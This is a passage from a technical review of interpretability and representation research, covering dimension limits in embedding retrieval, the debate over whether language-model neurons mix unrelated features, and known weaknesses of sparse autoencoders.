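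For example, suppose ten document vectors of length 1 point in different directions in a plane. The two documents closest to any query are always neighbours on the circle. There are 45 pairs of documents but only ten pairs of neighbours, so no query can return any of the other 35 pairs.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connect this restriction to sign rank. They use a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with a plus where the document is relevant and a minus where it isn't. The table's sign rank is the smallest number of dimensions in which query and document vectors can have dot products with exactly these signs. Ranking every query's relevant documents first takes either this many dimensions or one fewer. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high across tables, so no fixed number of dimensions is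 enough for every search task.

This limit is weaker when each query has few relevant documents. If no query has more than k, then 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents. For example, each document can be given a different number x and the vector (x, x², x³, x⁴). The query vector (24, −22, 8, −1) then finds documents 1 and 3, because its dot product with a document's vector is 9 − (x − 1)²(x − 3)², which is 9 for those two documents and lower for all others. For documents 1 to 5, the scores are 9, 8, 9, 0 and −55. The same method can return any pair from a collection of any size in four dimensions. In a later version of their paper, Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the sign rank for all sets of k documents depends only on k.

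The polynomial method is useless in practice because the scores are too close together. For vectors of length 1, the margin is the smallest distance between a score and the cut-off separating relevant from irrelevant documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculate the margin that such a construction guarantees in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* For pairs, it is about 10⁻⁸ with 46 documents and 10⁻²⁰ with 50,000, so rounding would destroy the ranking.

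They also prove how many dimensions a good margin needs. With unlimited dimensions, the best margin for returning every set of k documents out of n is about 1/(2√k), and a margin of this order requires on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions. For pairs from 50,000 documents, k·log(n/k) is about 20, times an unknown constant. The same formula appears in compressed sensing, and it is lower than the k²·log n for a fixed linear readout of features. Here one can choose the best query vector for each set, whereas a feature readout has to work on sums of fixed write directions.

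### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real embedding models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things a person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes apples?". Each query has two correct answers, all drawn from the same 46 documents. These documents form 1,035 possible pairs, and the queries cover nearly all of them. The models they tested in 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results.

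A smaller version contains only the 46 documents. The table gives the percentage of correct documents among the first 2, 10 and 20 results:

| Method | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 4.3 | 21.7 | 43.5 |
| E5-Mistral 7B, first 32 dimensions | 7.9 | 32.6 | 56.2 |
| E5-Mistral 7B, all 4,096 dimensions | 29.5 | 68.1 | 85.2 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per document | 83.5 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
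| BM25, keyword matching | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the documents and queries together, answered every query correctly. BM25, a keyword-matching method, did well because the queries and documents use the same words. Replacing the words in the documents with synonyms cut its score by nearly 90%.

More dimensions helped the embedding models, but a shortage of dimensions can't explain their failure. When Weller and colleagues optimised the query and document vectors directly, using the correct answers and no text, twelve dimensions were enough for all the pairs in the small version. By extrapolating from similar experiments, they estimated that 4,096 dimensions could be enough for every pair from 250 million documents. That estimate depends on the training method. Bangachev and colleagues needed far fewer dimensions when they replaced the usual loss,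 which compares the documents for each query, with one that scores each query–document pair separately.

### Good query vectors exist, but models don't find them

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether good query vectors exist for a given set of document vectors and whether a model can produce them. They kept the document vectors of two embedding models fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors retrieved more than 95% of the relevant documents. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than 50%, even after further training on similar queries.

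On LIMIT, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B learned the training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries. All the correct documents had appeared in training, so the model failed to learn a general rule for turning a query into a vector. A model with several vectors per document found 99.8%.

The 95% figure is a generous upper bound, because choosing each query vector separately doesn't require a rule that connects it to the query's wording. Wikum and colleagues prove that such a rule can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their artificial task, a small network with one hidden layer could answer every query correctly. But any learner that uses only averages over the training data, as many common methods do, would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. The correct documents depend on whether certain pairs of keywords contain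 an odd or even number of words from the query, so changing one word can change the answer completely. Real searches may not be this hard.

*The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) supports a larger role for dimension. It analyses 500 failed product searches by hand and attributes 40.2% of them to too few dimensions. When the researchers shortened the vectors, the easiest tenth of queries needed 32 dimensions and the hardest tenth needed 256. However, shortening a trained vector also discards whatever the model stored in the removed coordinates, so a model trained differently might need fewer dimensions.

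Imitating several vectors with one can require a very large number of dimensions. A model with several vectors per document compares each query vector with all of them and keeps the largest dot product. *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity* (2026) proves that, for some collections, reproducing the resulting scores to within ε with one vector per document takes at least m^(c/ε^(2−2δ)) dimensions. Here m is the largest number of vectors per document, δ can be any fixed number between 0 and 1, and c depends on δ. With a small δ, halving the allowed error nearly quadruples the exponent. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent AI system for mathematical research, presents this bound among its results. The bound covers the worst case, and a single vector can return the right documents without reproducing the scores.

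### Which limits would more dimensions remove?

TransE needs a different formula to handle symmetric or one-to-many relations. Adding dimensions would not help, because the proofs of its limits hold for any number of dimensions. Search that separates relevant from irrelevant documents by a good margin does require a minimum number of dimensions. Today's embedding models seem to be well above that minimum on LIMIT, where changing the training or using several vectors per document matters more than adding dimensions.

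It is less clear why language models do not encode some relations linearly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many names of people and companies for a model to encode linearly in one layer, which would make the layer's limited capacity part of the problem. Training data also seems to matter. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between how often a relation's answers occur in the training text and how well its map works. Training models of different widths on the same text would help separate these explanations. If capacity is the problem, the names of chief executives should become easier to read linearly as the models get wider, even though the text mentions them no more often.

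## Do single neurons in trained models mix unrelated features?

Vectors in a knowledge graph or a search system can point in any direction, but a neuron's axis is special because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. This makes neurons a natural place to check whether trained networks give each feature its own direction. For years, most interpretability researchers believed that neurons mixed unrelated features. In 2026, several groups looked again with better tools and newer models and found much less mixing.

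### The early evidence for mixing

The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) cited it as a reason to look for better units than neurons. They also rated neurons in a small one-layer language model for interpretability, from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

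Superposition seemed to explain these results, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features again.

Early evidence suggested that a network's design also affects whether its neurons mix features. Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinear function in a language model with one called SoLU. According to the forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, this change raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what the neuron responds to, from 35% to 60%. The summary warns that SoLU may have made other features harder to find, so the network as a whole may not be easier to understand.

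### Retraining the image network

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and in 2019 helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition in image models. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published example.

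Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the retrained version. Both versions had the same shortage of neurons, so the shortage can't be the whole reason the original neurons were hard to interpret.

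Cammarata tested this more directly by comparing networks across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that smaller networks had coarser neurons. One neuron in a smaller network covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If networks combined unrelated features when they ran out of neurons, the smallest ones should have mixed them most. The result instead resembles the toy models' other response to a shortage, which is to leave out less important features.

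The original architecture still produces confusing neurons when Cammarata retrains it. In a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization, the least legible ones expanded during training to detect related features. For example, a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated features.

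The retraining experiments are good evidence that this image network doesn't simply have too few neurons. But Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis, and what counts as legible or "adjacent" depends on the observer. Almost any two concepts can be linked by some chain of associations. Such a chain is more credible if someone watched the neuron grow than if they invented the chain afterwards, but it still doesn't show that later layers treat the concepts at its two ends as one feature.

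### One main job for each side

Neurons in most current language models can have positive and negative activations. In the common gated design, the neuron takes two dot products with the residual stream h, one with a gate vector g and one with a second vector u:

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h).

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that maps strongly negative inputs to nearly 0 and leaves strongly positive ones almost unchanged. When g·h is 4, the activation is about 7.9 if u·h is 2 and about −7.9 if u·h is −2. When g·h is −6, the gate is nearly closed, so the activation is close to 0 for either value of u·h. The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed write vector and adds the result to the residual stream.

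Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate units. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of these sides had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

These percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of sides had no arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, but the samples were small.

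The tool can also make a neuron appear to mix unrelated features when it doesn't. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". The software analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not detect the connection.

Cammarata's 90% estimate treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately. If the positive side responds to one subject and the negative side to an unrelated one, both sides are clean, but the line through them still carries two features. The estimate is therefore compatible with many whole neurons responding to two unrelated subjects, an arrangement that lets rare features share a line with little error.

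### Predicting what a neuron does

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Weak responses to unrelated text may therefore be common but have little effect, which gives some reason to count only strong activations.

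They also classified neurons by their roles in the network. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and how its output affected later ones, then grouped similar circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed the others. The exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

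AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions were useful for prediction. Given a description, a language model could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations reversed 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

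The damage test is the most informative of these, because it measures whether the description captures the activations that the model uses. A description can more easily omit some of a neuron's features and still get a high detection score. Suppose half the test passages make a neuron fire, and its description covers nine tenths of them. A judge that follows the description perfectly would misclassify only the remaining tenth, for an accuracy of 95%. Random passages are also easy to rule out, since few resemble those that make a specialised neuron fire.

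### One output for several inputs

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution each time, so Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron, for example, promotes "John" for both John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Its automated description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. A researcher who compared password cracking with biblical authorship would call the neuron polysemantic, although the same name fits both contexts.

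Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They read each neuron's output with the J-lens, a linear map from a middle layer's activations to the words those activations promote. Anthropic explains that researchers compute the J-lens by averaging the effects of small changes over many positions in text.

The words "at once" make this result narrower than the percentage suggests, because a neuron that promotes one concept with positive activations and another with negative ones adds only one of them at a time. The result also depends on the lens. Anthropic notes that some positions contribute very noisy estimates to the average. This noise can hide a weak second concept or make one appear that the model doesn't use.

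Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compare a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary and look for directions with high kurtosis, meaning that a few words score far above the rest. Neurons with one coherent concept tend to show this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, their method, ROTATE, separates other neurons into several such directions, which they call vocabulary channels.

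Both findings can be right. Several channels may concern related words, which Shone and Dunlap would count as one concept, or a channel may be visible in the weights but too weak to matter in most text. Researchers could test these explanations by removing one channel at a time and measuring the effect in the contexts where the neuron normally fires.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested neurons on practical tasks. Single neurons found harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons' write vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Heavily mixed neurons would make poor detectors, so these results support the view that many neurons are fairly specific, although the researchers chose neurons that looked suitable for each task.

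### Few neurons for one task

The strongest causal evidence for working with neurons came before the Goodfire studies. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that could control a language model's choice of verb form. After "The parents", for example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average.

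About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at different words separately, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly across four kinds of sentence. Replacing those neurons' activations with their averages, while keeping the rest unchanged, almost removed the preference. The neuron circuits were as small as circuits made from autoencoder features.

Arora and colleagues got this result by estimating each neuron's effect more accurately than earlier methods did and by measuring neurons before the layer combined their outputs. Earlier studies had often used the combined output as the neuron baseline, although its coordinates are not neurons. With the earlier estimation method, circuits built from those coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons. This difference supports the idea that the nonlinear function gives neuron axes a special role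 that a rotation would destroy.

The researchers also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The automatic method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model give the state instead of its capital.

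This shows that some neurons have specific, recognisable effects, but the other 234 neurons may not be as clear. Even the chosen neurons don't always match their roles neatly. For example, the group that promotes "Austin" includes a neuron whose description is words ending in "un".

A circuit can be small even if its neurons each respond to several unrelated features. Suppose a neuron takes part in verb agreement, French cookery and chess notation. It still counts as one neuron in the verb circuit, because the test sentences never involve cookery or chess. Arora and colleagues show that neurons are efficient units for explaining a particular behaviour, but this doesn't imply that every neuron has one meaning.

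### Four ways of counting

The four main studies of language models all favour neurons, but they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Which activations | What it treats as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Jobs of each side of a neuron | Mainly strong ones | A main job and its related offshoots |
| Tigges and colleagues | Groups of circuits that drive a neuron and use its output | Mainly the two extremes | Circuits with a similar role |
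| Shone and Dunlap | Concepts that a neuron adds at once | Sampled cases, with their sign | Related concepts |
| Arora and colleagues | Neurons needed for a particular output | Those with the largest effects on it | Does not test this |

An invented neuron that fires strongly for Colorado, weakly for tornadoes and negatively for recipes illustrates how the counts can differ. By Cammarata's method, it has two clean sides, with tornadoes perhaps an offshoot of Colorado. Tigges and colleagues might find three modes, or one dominant mode if the other firings barely affect later layers. Shone and Dunlap would count one concept for each firing if the write vector promotes a coherent set of words and its opposite promotes another. Arora and colleagues would count it as one neuron in a circuit for naming US states.

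This neuron's direction carries more than one feature. Its activation takes different values for Colorado and recipes, and both can affect the output. A low rate of unrelated outputs in a single firing therefore can't establish that each neuron has only one feature.

How broadly a concept is defined matters as much as the sign. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) found that language models reuse particular combinations of neurons across features with related meanings. A neuron in such a combination might help represent several kinds of vehicle, which a researcher could count as one feature, "vehicle", or as several. If the network distinguishes the vehicles only through other neurons, this neuron needs to represent only what they have in common. If the neuron instead mixed features arbitrarily, knowing that it represents cars would not help predict what else it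 represents.

### What the replies dispute

Other researchers still regard mixed neurons as common. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to explain neurons, reports that many activate on distinct and often unrelated patterns. It criticises automatic methods for forcing each neuron into one vague description. The conflict with Tigges and colleagues is smaller than it seems, because they also allow several modes, and a count of activation patterns includes cases like "John", where the patterns share an output.

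The most detailed reply to Goodfire is about removing weak activations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. The number rose sixfold in Qwen3 and 1.4-fold in Granite.

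They also point out that the 92.2% figure leaves out part of the model. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, in addition to the experts the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of the shared expert's neurons. Counting those neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if the rule ranks all active neurons together. Both shares are higher than the original 7.8%, though the model is still sparse by this measure.

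Another objection is that neurons inside an expert can look selective because the router sends that expert only similar tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

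These results limit how far one can generalise from a single model and suggest that fully explaining a large model's behaviour would be laborious. They don't show that individual neurons mix unrelated features, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for one token even if each neuron represented only one feature. The group plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

The choice of text could matter more. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, rare tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. A neuron could do one thing in ordinary text and another in these cases. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the best explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset, so the concern has some basis.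 It matters particularly for safety, because researchers want to predict how models will behave in situations that ordinary text seldom covers.

### Mixing without a shortage of neurons

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can come to mix unrelated features by chance, even when a network has more neurons than features. Before training, every feature has small random connections to every neuron. Training can strengthen a feature's largest connection and weaken the others, so the feature ends up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start. If two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, both can stay there.

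Such coincidences are more common than one might expect. If each of n features favours one of m neurons at random, any given pair has a 1/m chance of favouring the same one. The expected number of such pairs is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, this is about 50 pairs, even though there are ten neurons for each feature. It would take about 500,000 neurons to bring the expected number down to one. Training may separate some of these pairs, so the formula doesn't predict how many mixed neurons will remain. But a small share of arbitrary mixtures, which Cammarata's unexplained 2 to 4% might include, would not by itself be evidence that the network had run out of neurons.

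A neuron can seem to mix unrelated features when it only detects a word with several meanings. For example, a neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about rivers and about money might detect only the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines this possible confusion. One could test the neuron on "shore" and "lender". It should respond to both if it combines the two meanings, but to neither if it detects only the word "bank". The "John" neuron is a similar case on the output side, since two unrelated facts involve the same name.

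This test may not give a simple answer, because a neuron can detect a word form at one stage of training and both the form and one of its meanings at another. Cammarata's "iy" neuron first responded to a string of letters and later also to a phrase with the same meaning as "diy".

Other codes can also make neurons polysemantic without superposition. Besides a rotation of orthogonal features, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear codes and representations built from parts that don't correspond to separate features. A mixed neuron therefore has several possible causes, and telling them apart requires examining how training produced it or how later layers use it.

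### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Finding neurons with a single meaning doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Even if every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B had exactly one meaning, all 458,752 of them (14,336 in each of 32 layers) would still write into a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, giving 112 write directions per dimension. Even a single layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

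Each neuron's activation has its own coordinate inside the layer, so the neurons don't interfere there. But their output directions in the residual stream must overlap, and by the Welch bound the root-mean-square overlap is at least about 1/64.

This overlap is unavoidable, but it doesn't prove that different features overlap. If ten neurons all promote "John", they can share one direction without harm. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers can write the same feature along the same line. Having more than 4,096 neurons is therefore not enough for superposition, which requires more than 4,096 features with separate directions.

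Clean neurons make it likely that a model has more meanings than dimensions. Even if every group of 50 neurons shared a single meaning, Llama-3.1-8B would have about 9,200 different meanings, more than twice its number of dimensions. However, some of these could be sums of simpler features. "Texas" might consist of "US state" plus a few features for its location and culture, and its direction would then overlap with those of other states that share some of these features. The number of readable concepts is therefore not a reliable count of basic features.

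Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division, with superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, with errors that would probably not be worth correcting. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into active components and finds fewer components than neurons.

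The gated design suggests how a neuron could respond to a single feature even when many features overlap in the residual stream. Interference that leaves the gate nearly closed has little effect on the activation, so the neuron can respond only to a strong signal. The gate filters out small errors for that neuron but doesn't remove the overlap from the stream.

The number of active neurons also limits what the stream can preserve. The largest Gemma 3 model has 5,376 dimensions, and by inneratom-ai's count it needs about 286,000 neurons per token, or 53 for each dimension. If these neurons' activations varied independently, no method could recover all of them from the stream at the last layer. Sparsity would not help, because the active neurons alone outnumber the dimensions.

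Later layers must instead use information that many neurons contribute to, or the activations must be strongly related. This fits Shone and Dunlap's work on facts, where they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron can thus have a clear meaning even if its activation isn't stored separately in the stream.

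The crowded stream also makes it harder to read a circuit from the weights. A neuron affects one in a later layer through the dot product of its write direction with the later neuron's read directions. Llama-3.1-8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and most of their dot products will be nonzero even when the two neurons are unrelated.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, define interference weights as connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They argue that these would arise even if researchers knew every feature perfectly, because features still have to pass through the narrow residual stream. Anthropic had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. To study interference directly, Turner and colleagues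 trained a one-layer transformer and measured how much each connection affected the output and whether it helped or harmed predictions. Two neurons with clear meanings can have a strong connection that plays no role when the model processes ordinary text, so knowing what the neurons mean isn't enough to tell which connections matter.

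## Do the directions that researchers extract each stand for one thing?

The residual stream has no neurons, so even researchers who consider individual neurons interpretable need another way to find the directions it uses. They usually train a sparse autoencoder, which learns a list of directions. Training rewards it for reconstructing activations accurately with only a few directions active at a time, which is slightly different from rewarding it for matching each direction to one feature of the model.

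### How a sparse autoencoder chooses directions

A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector h into a long list of amounts, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h from them. Each entry i has a read direction rᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a write direction wᵢ of length 1. Its amount is

aᵢ = ReLU(rᵢ·h + bᵢ),

and the rebuilt vector ĥ is a constant vector plus a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … . Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise

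|h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes nonzero entries, which keeps most entries at zero. Some later designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and limit the number of active entries instead.

The penalty favours one meaning per entry when features usually occur alone. Suppose "French" has the direction (1, 0) and "formal" has (0, 1). An entry along (1, 0) reconstructs the activation of an informal French text with a penalty of 1 (leaving out λ). If the list contains (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) instead, reconstructing the same activation takes 0.71 of each, for a penalty of 1.41.

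The formula does not measure meaning. A formal French text gives (1, 1), for which the penalty is 2 with separate entries for "formal" and "French" but only 1.41 with a single entry along (0.71, 0.71). So if the list has room, training can add an entry for "formal French" even if the model has no such feature.

### Early successes

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They looked most closely at a set of 4,096 directions that one autoencoder learned. A rater gave these directions a median interpretability score of 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the neurons.

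One entry responded to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated the entry and 98% of those that activated it strongly. Subtracting the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No neuron was equivalent to the entry, and the neuron whose activity matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

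The entries were also fairly consistent between two transformers trained from different random starts. The median correlation between an entry's activity and that of its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million entries. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures as well as text, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the entries in the largest list were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers acknowledged that their list was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured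 the model's computation.

### One feature, several entries

The number of entries for a subject depends on the length of the list, which the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A list of 512 entries had one entry for it, a list of 4,096 had three, and a list of 16,384 had many more. A still longer list had over a hundred entries that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

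Some of these splits reflect real distinctions in the model. Of the three base64 entries, one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. The digit entry promoted digits as the next token much less than the letter entry. This makes sense because the model receives two neighbouring digits as one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

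Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited list would consist of an ideal set of true features, which shorter lists summarise. The "formal French" example is a reason to doubt this, because training can reward an entry for a combination of features even after every basic feature has its own entry.

### A general feature with gaps

A general entry can also stay at zero in some of the cases it should cover. Suppose "starts with L" has the direction (1, 0) and "lion" has (0, 1), so the word "lion" gives (1, 1). Using both entries incurs a penalty of 2. If the write direction of the "lion" entry turns to (0.71, 0.71), that entry can rebuild the whole vector with a penalty of 1.41, and the general entry can stay at zero. The general entry then means "starts with L, unless the word is lion". Researchers call this absorption, and Zhu and colleagues explain that it happens when one concept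 always implies another.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes such a case in a trained model. An entry that seemed to track a first letter failed to activate, while another entry carried the information about the letter and influenced the model's answer. None of the autoencoders tested identified first letters as well as a simple linear probe, and tuning their settings helped only partly. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar gap in their Arabic entry, which missed five instances of the prefix "al-" in a random sample. A different Arabic entry was active at each one.

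*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, measures absorption against the probe's direction. It identifies words for which the main entries for a letter contribute too little along this direction and other entries supply the rest. To avoid counting ordinary splits as absorption, it first adds to the main group any entry that clearly improves the classification. Zhu and colleagues required the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to improve by 0.03.

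Absorption matters for anyone who uses an entry as an alarm, because the feature can be present while the entry is at zero.

### Different random starts

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn different directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 directions each on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Just 30% of the directions appeared in both autoencoders. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty on their activations were more consistent than TopK autoencoders. The researchers conclude that the learned directions are a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete inventory of the features that the model uses.

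The entries that change seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable entries carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable entries had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

Together, the unstable entries covered similar low-dimensional parts of the space from run to run, so they were not just noise. Suppose a model's activations spread evenly in all directions within a plane. Many sets of entries can reconstruct them equally well, so the random start determines which set training finds. Two runs then learn entries that span the same plane, but none of their directions match.

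### Entries that ignore word sense

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested whether an autoencoder's entries distinguish the senses of a word such as "bank". They used sentences in which people had labelled the senses, and called an entry sense-blind if its activity hardly differed between two senses. In published autoencoders for GPT-2, 18 to 32% of the active entries in each layer were sense-blind. Autoencoders with four times as many entries gave nearly the same percentages, so a shortage of entries doesn't explain them.

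One entry did not distinguish between the different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its published description was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that sense-blind entries encode the form of a word rather than several compressed concepts. That explanation would fit an entry for "bank", but an entry that responds to 232 words can't identify any one of them. An entry for "noun" would also count as sense-blind, though nothing would be wrong with it. The percentages, which cover only words with several senses, therefore don't estimate how many entries mix meanings. These figures do suggest that changing such an entry is likely to affect both senses of a word.

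### Good scores with barely trained directions

If the scores of an autoencoder depend on finding the model's own directions, then one that can't find them should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by training autoencoders whose write directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. On Gemma-2-2B, these did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

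| Test | Fully trained | Write directions kept near random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting an entry's activity from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a single entry | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit still leaves considerable room for learning. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Fixing the write directions completely reduced the explained variance to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6.

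Training could also change the read directions, which determine when an entry is active. The description and detection tests measure only when an entry is active, so they provide little evidence about whether the write directions are right. At one setting, the detection score was 0.70 both with full training and with the write directions completely fixed. Fixing the read directions worsened the descriptions more, although about 30% of entries still scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

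Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of entries. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while a related design, BatchTopK, recovered only three features.

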